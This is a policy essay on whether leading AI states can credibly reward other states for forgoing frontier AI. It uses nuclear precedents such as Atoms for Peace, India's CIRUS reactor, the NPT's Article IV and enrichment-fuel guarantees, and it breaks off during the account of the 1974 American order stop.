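# Benefit-sharing offers to states that forgo frontier AI development

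## What is offered, to whom, and why such promises are hard to trust

In a benefit-sharing offer, a state that builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems proposes to share some of the benefits with a state that agrees not to build them. The benefits may include money, use of the systems, computing power, or a place in a joint research institution. Several of these proposals are modeled on nuclear bargains. From the 1950s, the United States and other nuclear suppliers offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes.

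*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and also the work of building them. A *leading state* is one whose companies or agencies build frontier AI and which would offer to share the benefits. A *laggard state* is behind the frontier and would agree to stay there in exchange. "Laggard" is not meant as a criticism.

The case for sharing benefits with a laggard state starts from the danger of a race. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that states competing to be first may take more risk than is good for everyone, and that sharing makes losing less harmful. A state sure of its share might do better by cutting its own AI spending than by competing in a winner-takes-all contest. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Michel Justen, 2024) adds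 that a state with a secure lead could slow down for safety work. Both arguments depend on the laggard state believing the promise.

### Who would receive the offer

The hardest case is a rival with its own frontier AI programme, which at present means China. China could make offers itself, but in a bargain with the United States it would be the one behind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, took American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A state that close could ask for a lot in return for forgoing development, but it also has reason to be wary. As Justen notes, China might fear that the United States would break the deal, keep sole control of a powerful technology and leave China with little in return for what it gave up.

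In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier AI. But according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, so even a capable middle power would give up fairly little by signing. Its bargaining strength may lie in the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML dominates the machines that print advanced chips, and the United States has had to work with the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea on its chip export controls. Justen suggests offering protection and money to key states in that supply chain. A country with this kind of leverage would keep it after promising not to build models, which makes the bargain safer for that country.

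Most countries have no prospect of a frontier programme, so they have little to give up. William Spaniel, a political scientist, models the nuclear equivalent in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019). He finds that a state will forgo weapons without being offered concessions if they would cost too much or if the threat of preventive war is credible. Only the remaining states receive concessions, which match the value of the programme they give up. By that logic, a poor country without data centres would get nothing for agreeing to forgo frontier AI.

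A country with money and electricity might be worth signing up early, even if it has no frontier models. Finke imagines a country far behind the frontier that acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit set by a treaty, and he notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point to market size as another source of leverage and suggest that India could use its market to press for better terms. They also warn that "sharing" can amount to dependency. If payment rises with the size of a state's AI programme, the state may speed the programme up to be paid more for giving it up, a risk that Justen acknowledges.

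### What a leading state could share

Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits into three groups, which follow the stages of AI production.

- *Development resources* are the inputs: skilled people, data, knowledge of training methods, and *compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run models. A leading state might subsidise cloud computing abroad, or open a shared pool of compute on the lines of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.
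- *Access to systems* covers finished applications, interfaces through which a customer's software sends requests to a model, and open models that anyone can download.
- *Financial proceeds* are portions of company profits or tax revenue, which could reach recipients as cash, as equity in AI companies or through a global fund.

Benefits in the same group can differ in how dangerous they are to share. Access to a model can mean *hosted access*, where the model runs on its owner's servers and the owner can watch its use and cut it off. It can also mean downloading the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run it without the maker's consent. Compute varies in the same way, since a supplier can end a cloud contract but cannot easily retrieve chips from a foreign data centre. The concern in each case is *capability transfer*, in which the recipient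 gains the means to build or run dangerous or frontier systems by itself. Money transfers the least capability, although enough of it buys chips.

Definitions of benefit sharing differ in scope. Dennis and colleagues include any effort to widen or speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes safety in its definition, whose three pillars are redistribution, technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Justen separates *benefit sharing*, which gives other states gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between giver and recipient, from *power sharing*, which does change it. This distinction suits a bargain over who may build what. His examples of power sharing are giving other states the weights of frontier models, offensive military technology or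 a veto over decisions to develop or deploy frontier AI.

Justen admits that the line between benefit sharing and power sharing is blurry. A financial investment is a standard case of benefit sharing, but it begins to look like power sharing if it is lucrative enough and the giver cannot take it back. He also doubts that benefits alone would secure the largest concessions, because a state that gives up its own advanced programme may insist on power, which is harder to take back than benefits.

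### The commitment problem

A commitment is *credible* when the party making it will still have reason to keep it later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed how a lack of credible commitments can lead two states into a war that both would rather avoid. In his model, one state is about to grow stronger. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, to avoid being attacked now. But no higher authority can enforce the promise, and once the state is stronger it will demand more. The other state foresees this and attacks before its rival grows stronger.

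In Fearon's model, the mistrust comes from the situation the states are in, not from misreading each other or unusual greed. He gives the example of Russia before 1914, whose leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans. Austria could not have relied on that promise, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder whatever its leaders had intended.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this into a general condition. Two parties divide a gain that arrives every year. They cannot bind themselves to future divisions, each can secure a share by acting alone at some loss, and the balance of power shifts over time. The rising party can credibly offer at most all of this year's gain, plus what will remain of later years' gains after it takes what it could secure alone from next year on. If the other party can secure more than that by acting alone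 today, it refuses, even when some division would leave both better off.

Powell wrote about wars and coups, but a wasteful AI race fits the same conditions. In an invented example, the gain is 1 a year and both states value each year's gain at 0.95 times the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. If they race, the leading state expects 12 and the laggard 5, and the race wastes the other 3. Both would therefore prefer a split of 13 and 7. But if the laggard stands still for a year, the leading state could then secure 17 alone. The laggard can count on only 3 from that point on, which is worth 2.85 today. Even with the whole first year's gain added, the best credible offer is worth 3.85. The laggard expects 5 from racing, so it races.

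Promises in an AI bargain are hard to trust because the two states act at different times. The laggard state makes its concession at once by letting its programme decay, as engineers leave and data centres go unbuilt. The leading state provides the promised benefits later, in instalments. By then the laggard's *fallback*, meaning what it could still do, and how fast, if the promised supply stopped, may be much weaker.

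A second illustration, again with made-up figures, shows what doubt costs the recipient. Suppose the benefit is worth b a year, starting now. The recipient discounts each further year by a factor d, and each year there is a chance c that the supplier cuts the benefit off for good. The payment due in n years then counts for b × (d(1 − c))ⁿ, and the whole stream is worth

b / (1 − d(1 − c)).

With b = 10 and d = 0.95, the results are as follows.

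| Yearly chance of cut-off (c) | Value of the offer | Yearly benefit needed to make it worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.10 | about 69 | 29 |
| 0.25 | about 35 | 57.5 |

A one-in-ten chance each year that the benefit will be cut off removes about two-thirds of its value. A state that valued its own programme at 100 would gladly accept the benefit if it were guaranteed, but would refuse it if it put the yearly risk of cut-off above roughly 5 per cent.

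The formula assumes that a cut-off leaves the recipient with nothing. If the recipient could return to a programme still worth 50, the offer at c = 0.10 would be worth about 102 instead of 69. A cut-off can also leave the recipient worse off than the formula assumes. Dennis and colleagues point out that a broken promise may make a country more vulnerable than it was before, because it had planned around the supply.

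Nobody can measure c for a real offer, but it is not zero even between close allies. According to *Locked in*, an article by the British think tank IPPR, the United States has already restricted access to the most advanced AI and has asked laboratories to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute. IPPR now sees a realistic possibility of Britain losing critical systems.

### Why the supplier's reason to pay shrinks

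In Spaniel's model of nuclear deals, one state keeps making concessions to another because stopping would make the recipient switch to a weapons programme, which would destroy the savings the two sides were sharing. This is encouraging for benefit sharing because the deal requires neither a court nor goodwill, but it does require that the recipient can still build weapons. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), Spaniel considers a state that expects to lose that ability. Its rival would like to promise continued concessions but will renege once the state can no longer build weapons.

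The threat of force can also remove a state's option to build later. *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2015) describes a state whose rival cannot credibly threaten preventive war now but will be able to later. That state must build now or receive no concessions afterwards. A state that lags in AI might well see a leading state with fast-improving military AI as such a rival.

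Whether a recipient's fallback of developing frontier AI itself weakens over time, as the equivalent does in the nuclear case, depends a good deal on chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in which two countries both stop advancing while their compute keeps growing. In its scenario, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years, so its fallback improves. The figures come from an illustrative calibration, and the model holds the frontier fixed. Most benefit-sharing offers would let the leader keep advancing, so the follower would have further to go each year. An offer that required the follower to give up its chips would also remove the compute growth that helps it in the model. How much compute the recipient keeps may therefore affect how long the bargain lasts more than the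 size of the yearly payment does.

Reputation is the other common reason to keep a promise. Finke expects that great powers in an AI agreement would comply mainly because a violation would harm their reputations. That harm is greatest if states with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with states that lack it, which he thinks is uncertain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a related promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. They identify a *power shift* problem, in which penalties that would restrain the United States today may do little to restrain it once AI has made it far stronger. Sums that look very large now could look trivial after massive economic growth, and a state that no longer needs the international system may care less whether others trust it. They also identify a *type shift* problem, in which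 a state's intentions change as its leaders are replaced or acquire new powers.

Growth that made a penalty trivial for the leading state would make a fixed annual payment trivial too, so the fear of a missed cash payment may be somewhat overdone. The state would find it harder to keep sharing anything that leaves the recipient strong. Patell and Guest do not think the wider problem is hopeless either. They think breaking a promise would probably still do some damage to a state's reputation, and that an adversary unsure whether overwhelming power is attainable would need less reassurance. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) is more pessimistic about technical guarantees that the first state to succeed will honour its promise to share, because rivals would have to cooperate to an unprecedented degree on their most sensitive security technology.

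Fearon notes that in the classical balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive for preventive war. The AI counterpart is power sharing, in which the recipient gets model weights, chips or decision rights that it keeps even if the supplier later changes its mind. This makes the promise easier to trust, but it can give the recipient much of the capability it agreed to forgo. Hosted access keeps that capability with the supplier, but it also lets the supplier cut the recipient off.

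Each nuclear bargain and each AI proposal raises three questions: whether the benefit is worth what the recipient gives up, whether the recipient can still rely on it after its own programme has decayed, and whether the benefit also gives the recipient the forbidden capability.

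## Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful technology

The first large offer of nuclear benefits did not require recipients to give up anything. In *Atoms for Peace*, an address to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the leading nuclear governments, including the Soviet Union, give part of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and especially electricity for regions short of power. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, and he saw it as a great virtue of the plan that it could start before any agreement on worldwide inspection.

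Eisenhower listed four aims: to give researchers everywhere enough material to work with, to begin shrinking the world's atomic stockpiles, to show that the great powers cared about more than armaments, and to open a new channel for talks. Stopping other countries from building bombs was not on the list. He told the Assembly that the knowledge would eventually spread to other nations, "possibly all others". Shrinking the stockpiles also favoured the United States. Two days later, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the country could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its position.

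The United States pledged the pool 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels both reactors and bombs, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 and Britain 20. Few countries used the pool, because dealing directly with the United States was easier.

Direct supply required a change in American law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had made the whole nuclear programme secret, and according to the Arms Control Association, its rules effectively banned releasing sensitive data even on industrial uses. A new Act in 1954 let the government share nuclear material and information with any country that signed an agreement for cooperation and promised to use them peacefully. By late 1956 the United States had negotiated such agreements with 39 countries.

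A typical early agreement covered a research reactor, which makes neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes but no electricity. The United States leased the fuel, which was uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and at first supplied no more than six kilograms of uranium-235 at a time, too little for a bomb. It offered to pay half the price of the reactor, up to $350,000. It also trained foreign engineers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, gave away technical libraries, and declassified hundreds of papers, many for a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955. In return, the recipient promised peaceful use and usually let American inspectors verify it. AI proposals imitate this exchange, which began in these bilateral agreements and does not appear in Eisenhower's speech.

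The early limits did not last, and by the 1960s the United States was exporting highly enriched uranium for the same kinds of reactor. Some of it was around 90 per cent uranium-235 and usable in weapons. From 1978 the United States spent decades persuading operators to switch back to low-enriched fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown, 2012) describes its two main jobs. One is *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting used to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The other is promotion, mostly through an aid programme called *technical cooperation*. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) examines this double mission for lessons about AI. The agency could not require anyone to contribute to the pool that Eisenhower had wanted it to manage.

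### What the United States wanted in return

American officials expected the aid to give the United States influence. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes a December 1957 National Security Council report predicting that American leadership in peaceful uses of nuclear energy would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. A 1974 government study counted foreign dependence on American supply among the advantages.

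Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, describes Atoms for Peace in a series she co-wrote as a bargain of access for oversight that also served to reinforce American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence. Other suppliers seem to have had similar motives. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) analyzed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers mostly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies. He found very little support for the idea that concern about non-proliferation guided their choices.

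A supplier's motives affect how far a recipient can rely on the supply. If the supplier's real aim is an alliance, it may overlook a good deal of bad nuclear behaviour by an ally, and it may cut off a country that has kept every nuclear promise but changed sides.

### CIRUS and the Indian test of 1974

Canada and the United States learned from their dealings with India that a promise of peaceful use was worth little without inspections. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with the 40-megawatt research reactor known as CIRUS (Canada-India Reactor, U.S.), and the United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water for it in February 1956.

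Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen than ordinary water, slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. A reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, which India could mine for itself, so India did not depend on other countries for enriched fuel. While the reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium. If the operators remove the fuel early, the plutonium is of the quality weapon designers prefer. As a rule of thumb, such a reactor makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. At 40 megawatts, running 70 per cent of the time, CIRUS could make 40 × 365 × 0.7 × 0.9 grams, or roughly nine kilograms a year. The device India exploded in 1974 is usually said to have contained about six kilograms.

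India still had to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel chemically, a step called *reprocessing*. It opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, in the mid-1960s, using chemistry that Western governments had declassified in the previous decade. Many of its nuclear scientists had trained in North America or Britain. India needed the reactor, the published research and the training, though each looked fairly harmless on its own.

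India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and had made a similar promise in the American contract for the heavy water. Neither agreement provided for international inspection, since the IAEA did not yet exist. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would reassess its cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material in an explosive. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS. India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion, which on its reading of the agreements broke no promise. The description was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers still hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and release natural gas.

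Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days of India's 1974 test and ended it in 1976. The cut-off delayed a power reactor that Canadians were helping to build in Rajasthan, but it did not affect CIRUS, the reactor that had made the plutonium for the test, which ran until 2010. The commitment problem here was the suppliers', because they had handed over the dangerous technology at the start and had little left to withhold that could get it back.

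The gift of CIRUS at least saved India time, though India might well have made a bomb without it. India later built Dhruva, a larger plutonium-producing reactor, largely by itself, but Dhruva did not start up until 1985, and its designers had a quarter of a century of experience with CIRUS.

The test changed American policy more than Indian policy. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of new historical work, says American policy lacked clear direction until the shock of the test made officials notice that civil exports could lead to weapons. The United States then pressed the other exporters to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By this time, French and West German firms were competing for reactor sales by offering looser safeguards and sensitive technology, including reprocessing and *enrichment*, which raises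 the share of uranium-235 to the level needed for reactor fuel or, if continued long enough, for weapons.

### The exchange in the treaty

By 1974 most governments had signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which was stricter than India's promise to Canada. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and India refused to join on those terms. Four of the treaty's articles set out the exchange between the two groups.

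| Article | Who owes it | What they owe | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives | The IAEA, under Article III |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states; all exporters | To accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use; to export only under safeguards | The IAEA |
| IV | All members | To respect the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information | Nobody |
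| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament | Nobody |

The treaty defines the duty not to build weapons far more precisely than the duty to share technology. Inspectors can count fuel rods, and a country that builds a bomb has plainly broken Article II. Article IV calls for the "fullest possible" exchange but sets no sum or deadline, and no tribunal rules on whether the suppliers have done enough. A dissatisfied member can complain at the review conference, which meets every five years. It can also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and it would keep its trained engineers.

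Article II of the treaty also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a member could not use India's defence that its nuclear test was a peaceful explosion. Article V instead promised members cheap access to any benefits of peaceful explosions. The nuclear-weapon states would have provided this access while keeping control of the devices, as Article I required. This arrangement is similar to hosted access in AI. No member ever took up the offer, because peaceful explosions turned out to have little use.

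At the first review conference, in 1975, the non-nuclear states harshly criticised the lack of progress on disarmament under Article VI. That September, as Gheorghe recounts in Gavin and colleagues, a Chinese vice-premier told his Romanian counterpart that treaties were pieces of paper that could be torn up at any time, and attributed the idea to Henry Kissinger. A review from the Council of American Ambassadors concedes that the nuclear powers "have never really delivered" on this part of the bargain. Arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in the early 2020s, but probably more because of the end of the Cold War than because of Article VI.

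Article IV had a different weakness. The historian Dane Swango, whose work Gavin and colleagues review, argues that the United States conceded little by agreeing to it. Washington was already giving civil nuclear aid and continued to choose recipients according to its broader interests. A promise to continue an existing policy is easy to believe, but it is a weak inducement because the other side would have received much of the benefit anyway.

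Countries could also benefit without joining the treaty. The United States sold power reactors to India in the 1960s, and India, Pakistan and Israel all belong to the IAEA without being parties to the treaty. Suppliers later tightened their terms. As Miller notes, in 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a recipient's facilities, including those it had built itself, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did the same in 1992. But in 2008 the Group exempted India from this condition at American urging. This gave a state that had built nuclear weapons access to the same market as states that had given up the right to them.

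### What technical cooperation delivers

For most developing countries, Article IV means the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. Much of the programme's work is in medicine, farming and water supply, and little of it involves power stations. In radiotherapy, a wrongly set machine can give a patient too much radiation or leave a tumour alive. USINFO's *NPT Article IV*, an American government account, describes how the IAEA sets up local standards for calibrating equipment, sends people to measure the accuracy of radiation beams, and runs a worldwide quality check with small radiation detectors. Ford (2018), an American assistant secretary of state, presents such help in the Vienna speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* as a benefit that the non-proliferation regime brings to the developing world.

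The sums are small. In the early 2020s the programme's main fund had a target of about €90 million a year for some 150 countries and territories, an average of €600,000 each, although donors add money for particular projects. A government with a serious weapons programme would not give it up for that amount. But few recipients have such a programme, so the sums are about what one would expect from Spaniel's model.

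Recipients of technical cooperation have complained for decades about how it is funded. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on safeguards, mainly from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute, while the technical cooperation fund depends on voluntary contributions. Developing countries have long asked for resources that are "sufficient, assured and predictable", as safeguards funding broadly is. They also complain that export controls, which the suppliers agree among themselves, take back part of what Article IV grants.

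Politics also affects who gets the aid. Countries whose foreign policy differs from that of the United States have tended to receive more of it while they sit on the IAEA's governing board, or after they make large nuclear concessions. So in some cases the aid does seem to be given in exchange for something, though more for a particular vote or concession than for staying in the treaty.

### Did civil aid spread the bomb?

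Political scientists have tested whether CIRUS was typical by comparing countries that received civil nuclear help with countries that did not, and their results conflict.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used the same set of more than 2,000 cooperation agreements as in his work on suppliers' motives. He found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced a security threat. The assistance makes a bomb easier to build before the recipient wants one, and a later crisis may give it a reason to build one. Fuhrmann found the pattern even for aid that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

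*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies to Fuhrmann from four scholars in the same journal, along with his answer. One of the four, Matthew Kroenig, blames a much narrower class of help in his book *Exporting the Bomb*, published that year. He singles out enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can share most civil technology fairly safely as long as they withhold those few items, whereas Fuhrmann's view implies that sharing the rest would still be unsafe.

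*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation, which earlier studies had left out. It found more weapons programmes among countries that had received IAEA aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. The result is awkward for the IAEA, which is also responsible for safeguards. However, the finding concerns fuel-cycle aid and should not be applied to aid for radiotherapy.

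In both findings, cause may run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors, training and advice on the fuel cycle, which would make recipients look more dangerous even if the assistance had no effect.

Miller looked only at nuclear energy programmes, meaning power reactors in operation or under construction, and left out research reactors and agreements that produced no results. His data cover each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. He paired a country's reactors in one year with its weapons decisions in the next to reduce the risk of mistaking effect for cause.

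| Power reactors | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| None operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| At least one operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

The difference between the last two rows is only weak evidence against nuclear energy, even though the chance of starting a weapons programme more than doubles. Multiplying the percentages by the country-years gives only about 15 programme starts in the whole dataset, about four of them in the bottom row. If energy programmes made no difference, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Much of the gap also depends on Iran, whose power project was dormant when its weapons programme began.

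Countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models with different controls and measures of nuclear energy. Seven estimated that an energy programme made a country less likely to start a weapons programme, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine at the usual 95 per cent level. Among the models that controlled for wealth and industry, the one least favourable to his argument put the yearly odds of starting a weapons programme 40 per cent higher in countries with an energy programme. In the same model, a basic industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven.

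Miller then compared success rates among the 17 countries that had pursued nuclear weapons since 1954. Four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded (44 per cent), against three of the eight without one (38 per cent). North Korea arguably belongs in the first group, and moving it there changes the rates to 50 per cent and 29 per cent. The comparison is weak evidence because reclassifying one country changes the gap so much. Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power, and they rule out a large effect more convincingly than a small one.

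Miller's results conflict with Fuhrmann's less than the titles of the two articles suggest. Miller lists 24 countries that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also among the seven countries in his data that pursued weapons without an energy programme. Fuhrmann's measure includes those countries' nuclear contacts, while Miller's counts them as having no energy programme. Some of the agreements may have come after the decision to seek weapons. Still, research reactors and training may raise the risk while ordinary power stations add little. Miller's definition excludes CIRUS because it was a research reactor.

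Miller gives a political explanation for the weak link between nuclear power and weapons programmes. A power programme gives a country technical means, but it also attracts attention. Foreign firms visit, intelligence agencies have known sites to watch, and the reactors usually come with safeguards. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency saw no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to make real progress towards a weapon by the 1990s. Iraq instead enriched uranium in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War of 1990–91 interrupted the work.

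A power programme also gives other countries leverage, because they can cut off its fuel. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which need enriched fuel. Miller counted 31 countries with working nuclear energy programmes and only 12 that made fuel rods for such reactors, 11 of them members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government that tries to build a bomb may therefore lose electricity as well as its reputation. India faced no such pressure over the CIRUS reactor because it ran on natural uranium.

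Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civil cooperation can hamper weapons work in developing countries. His case is Yugoslavia, which considered a bomb but, by Miller's coding, never made a serious attempt to build one. One country cannot establish the general claim, but it gives reason to question the assumption that aid always adds to capability.

Whether the benefit also gives the recipient the forbidden capability therefore depends on what the supplier keeps under its control. Light-water reactors seem to have been tolerable because suppliers kept control of the fuel and inspectors kept visiting. Miller credits this to decades of deliberate policy by governments that had worried about proliferation from the start. A recipient may see the arrangement differently, since the control that reassures the supplier also lets it cut off fuel to the recipient's power stations.

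### Why states joined the treaty

Gavin and colleagues doubt the account, common among diplomats, that the treaty was a simple trade in which countries renounced the bomb in exchange for disarmament and civil technology. The historians they review describe two superpowers that worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons because each wanted to keep them from its friends as well as its enemies. China's 1964 nuclear test made the negotiations urgent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a similar argument from Boudreaux and colleagues, who hold that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the number of nuclear states. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding.

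The reasons so many states accepted the offer are harder to identify than the reasons for making it, because governments rarely give up something valuable for only one reason and do not always state the real one.

For American allies, protection probably mattered more than reactors. A country under the American nuclear umbrella had less need for its own bomb. Gavin points out that the umbrella required the United States to have more nuclear forces, so the protection that persuaded allies to sign worked against the disarmament promised in Article VI.

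Technology did play a part in West Germany's case, but far more than a research reactor was involved. The United States supported Urenco, a joint British, Dutch and West German venture to enrich uranium, partly because it believed this would make West Germany more likely to sign the treaty. Britain hoped that working together would make it harder for the Germans to divert uranium to weapons. The venture gave an advanced industrial state a share in one of the most sensitive technologies, which in an AI bargain would count as power sharing.

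The experience of Argentina and Brazil suggests that a rival's restraint is important. Both had nuclear programmes that worried outsiders, and both stayed out of the treaty for decades. They first reassured each other through their own agreements, and joined the treaty only in the 1990s. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe the treaty as an effort to "catalyze and codify national decisions" not to acquire nuclear weapons. In these two cases, it mostly codified decisions the countries had already made. The same is likely true of the many members that never had the means or the wish to build a bomb.

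American pressure worked best on countries that depended on the United States for both defence and reactors. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, while it was buying power reactors from North American suppliers and under pressure from their governments. In early 1976 it dropped a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after the United States cast doubt on the reactor sales and the wider relationship. The threat of losing peaceful technology had a strong effect on South Korea, but it is hard to separate from the threat to the alliance, which Seoul had at least as much reason to fear.

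Egypt is the clearest case of a country that joined the treaty partly for the technology. It signed in 1968 but refused to ratify while Israel stayed outside. It ratified in February 1981, in large part because it wanted foreign power reactors, and concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that year. Egypt never got an American reactor. Money was short, and Egypt shelved its plans after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Construction of its first power reactor, supplied by Russia, began in July 2022, 41 years after ratification.

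## Nuclear fuel guarantees: the Tarapur and Eurodif failures and the fuel banks

Most countries that run light-water reactors buy their enriched uranium abroad. Suppliers would like them to keep doing so, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 100,000 units a year, according to a 1975 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one bomb, takes roughly 5,000. A plant sized to fuel one reactor could therefore make enough for about 20 bombs a year if its operators reconnected the machines for that purpose.

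Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes in the early stages. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 5 per cent removes all but 19 of them and takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Enriching it to 20 per cent leaves four and takes about nine-tenths of the work. A state with an enrichment plant and a stock of reactor fuel is therefore much closer to a bomb than a state that only has reactors.

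A country that buys its nuclear fuel forgoes the dangerous enrichment plant and receives the fairly harmless product. A state that lags in AI would make a similar trade if it accepted a benefit-sharing offer. Buying fuel works only while deliveries continue. GAO estimated that an enrichment plant takes about eight years to build, and reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, so a customer without a plant has a poor fallback if supply stops.

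### The American order stop of 1974

In the early 1970s the United States was the only country that enriched uranium for foreign customers on a large scale. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned three enrichment plants, offered these customers fuel for the working life of their reactors, on much the same terms as it offered American utilities. The agreements behind these sales promised "equitable access", and American officials had told other governments that this meant first come, first served.

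In 1973 the AEC began requiring customers to commit eight years before their first delivery and to buy at least ten years' supply, so that it could plan ahead. Customers who wanted deliveries to begin between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. Then the oil crisis made nuclear power more attractive. Western European customers, who had shown little interest in March 1974, submitted 33 requests by the deadline. The AEC had signed contracts to fuel 273,000 megawatts of reactor capacity and had requests for another 91,000, but its plants could support about 320,000 at most.

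On 9 June the AEC stopped signing contracts. On 6 August it announced firm contracts for all 15 outstanding American requests and 33 of the foreign ones, and said it would take no more long-term orders. It offered only conditional contracts for the other 45 foreign requests. These would take effect if American regulators let utilities reuse plutonium from spent fuel, which would save uranium. President Nixon promised the same day that the United States would supply these customers whatever the regulators decided. He left office three days later, and in 1977 President Carter postponed plutonium reuse indefinitely.

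The AEC had a good reason to stop, since its rules forbade it to sell more than its plants could produce. How it divided the limited supply probably damaged the guarantee more. While ordinary customers waited, it signed provisional contracts for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them. If the AEC had filled requests strictly in the order they arrived, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 firm contracts it wanted, and Western Europe one of 33. After consulting the State Department, the AEC moved five contracts from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain. This was arguably fairer, but customers had relied on a different rule.

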